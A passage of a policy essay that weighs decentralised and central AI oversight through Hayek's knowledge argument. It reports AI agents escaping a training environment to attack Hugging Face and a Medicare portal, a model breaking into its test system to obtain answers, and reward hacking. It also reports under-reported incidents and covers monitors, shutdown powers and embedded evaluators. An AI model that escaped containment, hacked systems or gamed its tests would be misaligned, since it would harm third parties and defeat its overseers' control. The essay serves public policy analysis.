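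Customers hardly appear in the table, although the Discovery premise is about what people find out by using a technology. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times, Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue for distributing power broadly so that more people can help society withstand the harm AI does. They compare this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belts. Hugging Face's defence fits their argument well. But nobody outside OpenAI could have learned beforehand how the prototype behaved, because hardly anyone even inside OpenAI had used it.

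Opponents of central oversight can fairly point out that no government was the first to notice either break-in, though governments had little chance to notice what happened in OpenAI's tests. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to Reuters. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how well a regulator would do if developers had to tell it what they knew.

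The victims' ability to protect themselves varied greatly. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security staff and models. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, and it still missed the agent. A small charity or a rural clinic would probably miss it too. People have local knowledge of their systems, but they can't use it if they don't know that anything has happened.

The Recovery premise has held so far. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, and OpenAI shut down the prototype and its relatives. OpenAI also became much better at detecting escapes. On 20 September, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company detected within minutes that an agent had left its closed environment and reached an outside chatbot. But the training run wasn't set to stop automatically and continued for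 another two hours before human reviewers intervened. That delay didn't matter much when the agent was consulting a chatbot, but it would matter a great deal if the harm could spread or couldn't be undone.

### Incidents missing from the record

According to California's lawsuit, cited in the same article, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents by mid-November, but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If the figures are right, the public could study only about a third of the incidents the company knew about.

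Nobody knows how many incidents the company has missed. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing Fortune, reports that developers run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to watch them. Staff may see scores rise without seeing how the agents raised them. The known cases are also likely to be the easier ones to detect. The agents at Hugging Face took thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face still needed good monitoring to catch them. OpenAI found the less conspicuous agent in the Medicare portal only because it had kept the logs and later searched them.

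Outsiders have found some of the others. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. If the researchers published a full list of what they had found, statisticians could compare it with the developers' lists to estimate how many breakouts both groups had missed, as with the two teams inspecting the same machine. The estimate would probably be too low.

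Rivals can also find problems. In October the developer Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Cohere competes with Alibaba, so other testers should check the claim. But a developer's competitors have a motive to look for its faults that the developer and its customers don't share, which is one of the better reasons to expect decentralised discovery to work.

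### What people had predicted

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". This is largely true as a pattern prediction, in Hayek's sense. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and several colleagues warned in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that a system might earn its reward in a way its designers never intended, a fault they called reward hacking. That year OpenAI described a program that had learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling and hitting targets, without finishing the race.

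OpenAI disclosed a closer precedent in its September 2024 safety report on its o1 model. During a cybersecurity test, the target computer failed to start, so the model could not complete the task as intended. The model got into the system running the test and obtained the answer from there. OpenAI thought the incident harmless. Less than two years later, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also begun with tasks they could not complete as intended.

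The test's scoring made the problem worse. The researcher Brad Knox and two co-authors concluded that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, Financiarul reports. An agent that had already failed therefore had nothing to lose by cheating. Designers of school exams learned long ago to punish cheating more heavily than failure, so predicting this fault required no special knowledge of AI.

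Nobody seems to have predicted details such as the date, the victim or the 1,200 agents sharing notes, but OpenAI didn't need them to take precautions. It reported in August that the safeguards it already used on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. People could predict the danger and OpenAI already had a remedy, so by Wildavsky's own test this was a case for anticipation.

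An OpenAI spokesman complained that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Vanguard USA. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it is a poor defence against the charge that the company should have foreseen the danger.

### What lawmakers missed

Officials did much worse at predicting which technology they would need to regulate. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't have a single intended purpose. About ten months earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which could write essays and simple computer code.

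National governments first addressed the gap in November 2021, with an article that mostly exempted general-purpose systems. ChatGPT came out a year later. In December 2022 the governments proposed applying some of the strict rules to general-purpose systems that might be put to risky uses, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models. The final Act of 2024 has a chapter on these models, and the duties took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the first draft.

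This is a good example of the knowledge problem, and people who oppose regulating AI are right to use it. But the drafters covered too little, so their mistake doesn't support a general expectation that ignorant officials will regulate too much. Lawmakers also corrected it before the Act applied to anybody. The slow pace of European legislation, which critics often complain about, gave them time to notice what they had left out.

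Legislators then had to decide which models were dangerous enough for extra duties under the Act, and they chose a threshold based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". President Biden's order of October 2023 had used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California adopted the 10²⁶ figure later that year. Such a threshold is attractive because it requires very little foresight. A developer knows roughly how much calculation it will use before training starts, and a regulator doesn't have to predict what the model will be able to do.

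The European figure aged quickly. GPT-4, from March 2023, was the first model known to exceed it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30, so a rule meant for a few exceptional models covered dozens. Meanwhile, developers were getting more out of less calculation. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters a model uses at each step by the number of word fragments it reads in training, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, this gives

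6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or about a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer built on that model, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding a month later.

The threshold also doesn't distinguish between models of the same size. OpenAI describes the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sold to the public. But the prototype played a much larger part in the attack, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A rule based on scale would probably have treated the two alike. Lawmakers expected the threshold to go out of date, and the Act lets the Commission change it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

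### Forecasts and tests

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts said 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters said 2.3 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute's more recent surveys suggest that the median expert still underestimates progress.

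These results are a good reason not to base rules on forecasts of AI's abilities, but they don't favour separate actors over a central authority. The institute pools the independent judgements of many people, which is about as decentralised as forecasting can be. An official who had trusted the median forecast would also have prepared too late. Thierer worries about officials who act on imagined worst cases, but so far forecasters have usually underestimated what AI would be able to do.

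Testing has done better than forecasting. In another of the institute's studies, published in 2025, most of the experts in biology and biosecurity expected that AI would not match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. The institute tested this with specialists and found that an OpenAI model released that April had probably reached that level already. The experts had been wrong about what an existing model could do, and the testers needed only access to the model and a set of difficult questions to find out.

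## Ways to combine local learning with central oversight

A test of an AI model is useful only if someone outside the company has access to the model and someone can act on a bad result. The testers and the people who act can work for different organisations. Several designs split the work between a central authority and people closer to the technology. These designs should appeal to anyone who accepts part of the argument from knowledge but not its conclusion.

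### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments decide what AI companies must achieve and leave private regulators to work out how. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee. They released a first version of the idea in 2019.

For example, a government might require self-driving cars to have a reasonably low accident rate. It would license several private regulators, and every car company would have to hire one. The regulators could write rules and send inspectors, or build software that samples a company's data automatically. The government would check whether the cars under each regulator met the target, and could revoke the regulator's licence if they didn't.

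This takes much less knowledge than writing the rules would, because the government has to know what result it wants and be able to measure it, but doesn't need to know how the cars' software works. Hadfield and Clark think legislatures struggle to turn laws into technical requirements fast enough. They also worry that governments now hand that job to industry bodies, which then make value judgements that belong to elected politicians. In their scheme, regulators compete to find better methods, so competition serves as a discovery procedure for regulation as well as for products.

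Letting companies choose their regulator risks a race to the bottom, because they can hire the least demanding one. Banks, for example, chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government police the market by auditing the regulators and setting rules for how they compete. An experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists described in 2013 suggests that this can work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles when the true figure was 59 per cent. The state then changed the terms for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. It assigned each of these factories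 an auditor, paid the auditors from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and their factories cut their pollution.

A government can't easily judge regulators by their results when the harm is a rare catastrophe rather than something officials can measure repeatedly, such as chimney smoke. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 3 per cent chance. After five years the strict regulator has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one an 86 per cent chance, so the government will probably see two clean records and be unable to tell which regulator is stricter. It would have to test them another way, perhaps by hiding a known fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Such tests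 require some of the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark hoped the government wouldn't need.

### What California has done so far

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create part of such a market. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws after the start of 2029 to join a public register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would bias them. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who can show expertise in AI risk.

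Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit, so the market has no guaranteed customers. The audits measure compliance with existing state law rather than results such as accident rates, so the state will have trouble telling good auditors from lax ones. A company does get some benefit in court, where an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its model did harm. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* notes that the original bill could have protected developers of certified models from liability. That would have attracted more customers and given them a stronger reason to seek a lenient certifier.

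Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to consult experts on stronger ones. Hadfield was one of the four experts, and the November report is much closer to her design. The state would set safety standards for large developers, and licensed auditors would turn the standards into tests and run them throughout a model's development. The auditors would give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model that threatened an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

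The report suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies, as Gujarat did. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Assigning auditors would remove much of that pressure, but it would also remove most of the market, since auditors would compete for the state's approval instead of for clients. For catastrophic risks this is probably worthwhile, because clients are no more able than the state to judge from past disasters which auditor is best.

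None of the November plan is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power.

### Local trials that somebody compares

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin use the term "experimentalist governance" for an arrangement they found in the European Union. Central and local officials agree on a broad goal, such as clean rivers, and on a way to measure progress. Each local body then pursues the goal as it thinks best, but it has to report its results and let its peers question them. Central officials need to know only enough to tell which local bodies are doing better. Everyone uses the comparison to revise the goal and the methods, and the cycle starts again.

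Noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it. In 2000 the EU set a goal that its rivers and lakes should be in good condition by 2015, but in 2018 the European Environment Agency reported that only about 40 per cent were in good ecological condition. The American nuclear industry has had more success with comparing its plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, its companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers from other plants to inspect and grade each one, and unplanned shutdowns became far rarer over the following decades. But peers are more persuasive when an official can close the plant. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, and the owner replaced the plant's leaders only after government regulators closed it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

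The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many independent bodies of different sizes make decisions and none is in charge of all the others. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police forces. Small and medium-sized forces generally did better at patrols and emergency calls than large ones serving similar neighbourhoods, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. A similar division for AI would let each hospital decide how its doctors use a model, while a few well-equipped laboratories tested models for everybody.

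Ostrom is best known for her work on fisheries, pastures and irrigation. Fishermen who share a bay can often see who takes too much and shame or fine him. An AI agent can harm people on another continent who have never heard of its developer, so no local group includes both the people responsible and the people harmed. Ostrom wanted larger bodies above the small ones to deal with problems of that size. For frontier AI, this might leave the small bodies with little to do about the worst risks.

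### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a limited number of customers, under supervision and sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. The regulator has to judge how small to keep the trial so that people can bear a bad result, but doesn't have to predict what the product will do.

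Giulio Cornelli and three other economists found that firms that entered the British regulatory sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than similar firms that didn't. Investors evidently value the regulator's attention. The economists didn't measure whether the trials uncovered dangers sooner, so their study doesn't test the argument that sandboxes help people learn about risks.

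In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew common prescriptions without a doctor, on condition that doctors checked the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 renewals, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will appear among the 250. If it makes one in 10,000, the chance is about 2.5 per cent. The trial is therefore likely to reveal common faults, but somebody has to keep watching for rare ones after it ends. Any sandbox also has to contain the system being tested, which OpenAI's test environment failed to do in July.

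### Pooling reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air-traffic instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the other airline's crew.

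The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their mistakes, but few trusted it because it could also take away their licences. In 1976 it handed the collection of reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, looks for patterns and publishes warnings. The FAA generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report to NASA within ten days. A central body can learn about risks this way with little foresight, but it must give people a reason to report honestly.

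Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code that both OpenAI and Anthropic signed sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare portal. California's November report proposes cutting the state's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

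A reporting deadline starts only when the company knows about the incident, so it would have made no difference during the weeks before OpenAI found the break-in. The European duty also covers only serious incidents, not near misses, and it's doubtful that the notes OpenAI's agents left for one another in May would have counted. NASA's system collects mostly reports of near misses, but it would be hard to copy because it protects pilots by hiding them among thousands of others. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report about 1,200 agents would identify the company even with names removed. Individual employees are easier to protect, and the Californian report's proposals would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former staff.

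Regulators can also have the reports and fail to use them. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

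In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access an employee has, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Until recently, most outside evaluators saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

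Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work at the company. Its six members have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged papers or the models' architecture. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

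OpenAI's arrangements of 16 November are narrower. The company brought in four organisations, each for a defined task. Apollo, for example, is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody from the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

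According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack and has since lost his job there, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

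The limits on conversation are probably the most damaging, because even OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know what some of their staff had seen before the attack. An evaluator won't know to ask for an interview with someone if he doesn't know that person has relevant knowledge, and whoever draws up the approved list has to know in advance which employees know what. An evaluator who could read staff messages and chat with employees in the canteen would avoid much of this problem.

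The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is funding the work of the consultancy Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them, but any blind spot in its methods will affect both. Evaluators who find a danger can mostly just publish it. They can't stop a training run, so they depend on a manager or an official to act on their warnings.

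### One rule or fifty

State laws in the United States are decentralised experiments, but some admirers of Hayek want Congress to override them. In 2024, Thierer proposed that Congress impose a "learning period" with almost no new AI-specific regulation, during which federal law would also displace state rules. He wants innovators to do the experimenting and thinks a patchwork of state laws would stop them.

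Defenders of state authority usually cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may act as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The Oklahoma law he was defending required a licence to start an ice company, so Thierer would probably have disliked it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, used the same image on 1 December. He wants AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, and thinks other lawmakers could build on what states try.

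Hayek can be cited on both sides of the debate over local regulation. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that where collective action is needed, local authorities are the next best thing to private enterprise, because competition between them allows experiments with different methods. But in a 1939 essay on federations, he welcomed the prospect that free trade between member states would leave each state little power to regulate.

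The two sides differ mainly over what Brandeis called "risk to the rest of the country". A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if California restricts how it may train that model, Texans get the Californian version without having voted for it. If several large states can each do this, the strictest one decides for everybody, which is the unilateralist's curse in its veto form. State rules may also conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, complained on the same panel as Fiefia that some state laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. His group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

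A lax state rule can also affect other states, because a model trained under it can hurt people in all of them. If a federal rule is mistaken, however, lawmakers have no state with a different rule to compare it with. States can also revise their laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it with a milder one in May 2026. The original never took effect, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

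How far a state's AI law affects other states depends on what it regulates. A law on how Colorado's employers use AI in hiring mostly affects Colorado, while a law on training AI models affects everybody. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division on 22 November, in which Washington would oversee national and international risks and states would govern uses in the areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This resembles William Clark's advice to keep rules local unless the risk spreads. Disclosure duties don't fit the division neatly, because their effects on other states are mostly beneficial. When California makes a developer publish its safety plan, people in Texas can read it too. However, needing a separate audit for each state would burden a company.

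As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation already displaces laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these actions is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law.

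The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and Fiefia still objects to such a provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Transparency, audits and incident reports all reveal scattered knowledge, so someone who takes Hayek seriously should want to be sure that the federal duties are at least as good as the state ones before giving those up.

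On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, so this version has better prospects than the old one. It should reassure people who fear a weak national standard. But it doesn't resolve Schruers's objection, because a company that trains one model for the whole country would still have to follow the strictest large state's rules.

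### How the designs treat the four premises

| Design | Premises it accepts | What the centre must know | Unrecoverable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Dispersion, and Discovery for methods of regulation | Which results it wants and whether it is getting them | Past results can't identify a lax regulator, so the state must test regulators directly |
| Experimentalist governance | Dispersion, Discovery and Recovery | Who is doing better | Comparison comes too late |
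| Polycentric governance | All four for local problems | Which tasks need a larger body | Local bodies can't contain it |
| Sandboxes | Discovery, and Recovery within the trial | How small and how well contained a trial must be | Safe only if containment works the first time |
| Incident reporting | Dispersion, Discovery and Recovery | What to ask for and how to get honest answers | Near misses may give a warning |
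| Embedded evaluators | Dispersion inside the developer | Whom to trust with access | Can warn in advance, if somebody has the power to stop |
| State laws above a federal floor | Dispersion, Discovery and Recovery, applied to rules | The minimum that every state needs | One strict state may protect the others, but only a strong floor stops a lax one from endangering them |
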